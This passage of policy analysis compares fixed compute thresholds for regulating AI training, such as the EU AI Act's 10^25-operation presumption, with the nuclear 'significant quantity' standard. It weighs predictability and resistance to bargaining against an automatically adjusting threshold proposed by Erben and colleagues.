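A published number also makes the law predictable. A company planning a training run of 5 × 10^24 operations knows the EU presumption will not apply, and one planning 5 × 10^25 knows it will. Neither has to guess how an official will judge the capabilities of a model it has not yet trained. The SQ similarly lets inspectors plan the same kind of work in friendly and unfriendly countries without first having to agree on what each government intends.

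A number is also harder to bargain over than a judgment. A company with a valuable product can dispute a test result, and an official under political pressure can find reasons to agree with the company, but neither can easily deny that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations exceeds a threshold of 10^25. The AI Act's rebuttal procedure allows some bargaining, but the provider has to argue from the model's capabilities and starts with a presumption against it. The SQ has outlasted the 2015 deal with Iran, but it has also stayed the same despite good reasons to lower it, so durability is a benefit only while the number is roughly right.

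Erben and colleagues describe a threshold that would adjust automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. It would keep the number of covered models manageable without a new political decision every few years. But it would lose some of the predictability that makes a fixed number useful, because a company could not be sure which rules applied to its model until it knew how much compute its largest competitor had used. The threshold would also rise as the largest runs grew, even if developers were learning to build dangerous models with less compute.
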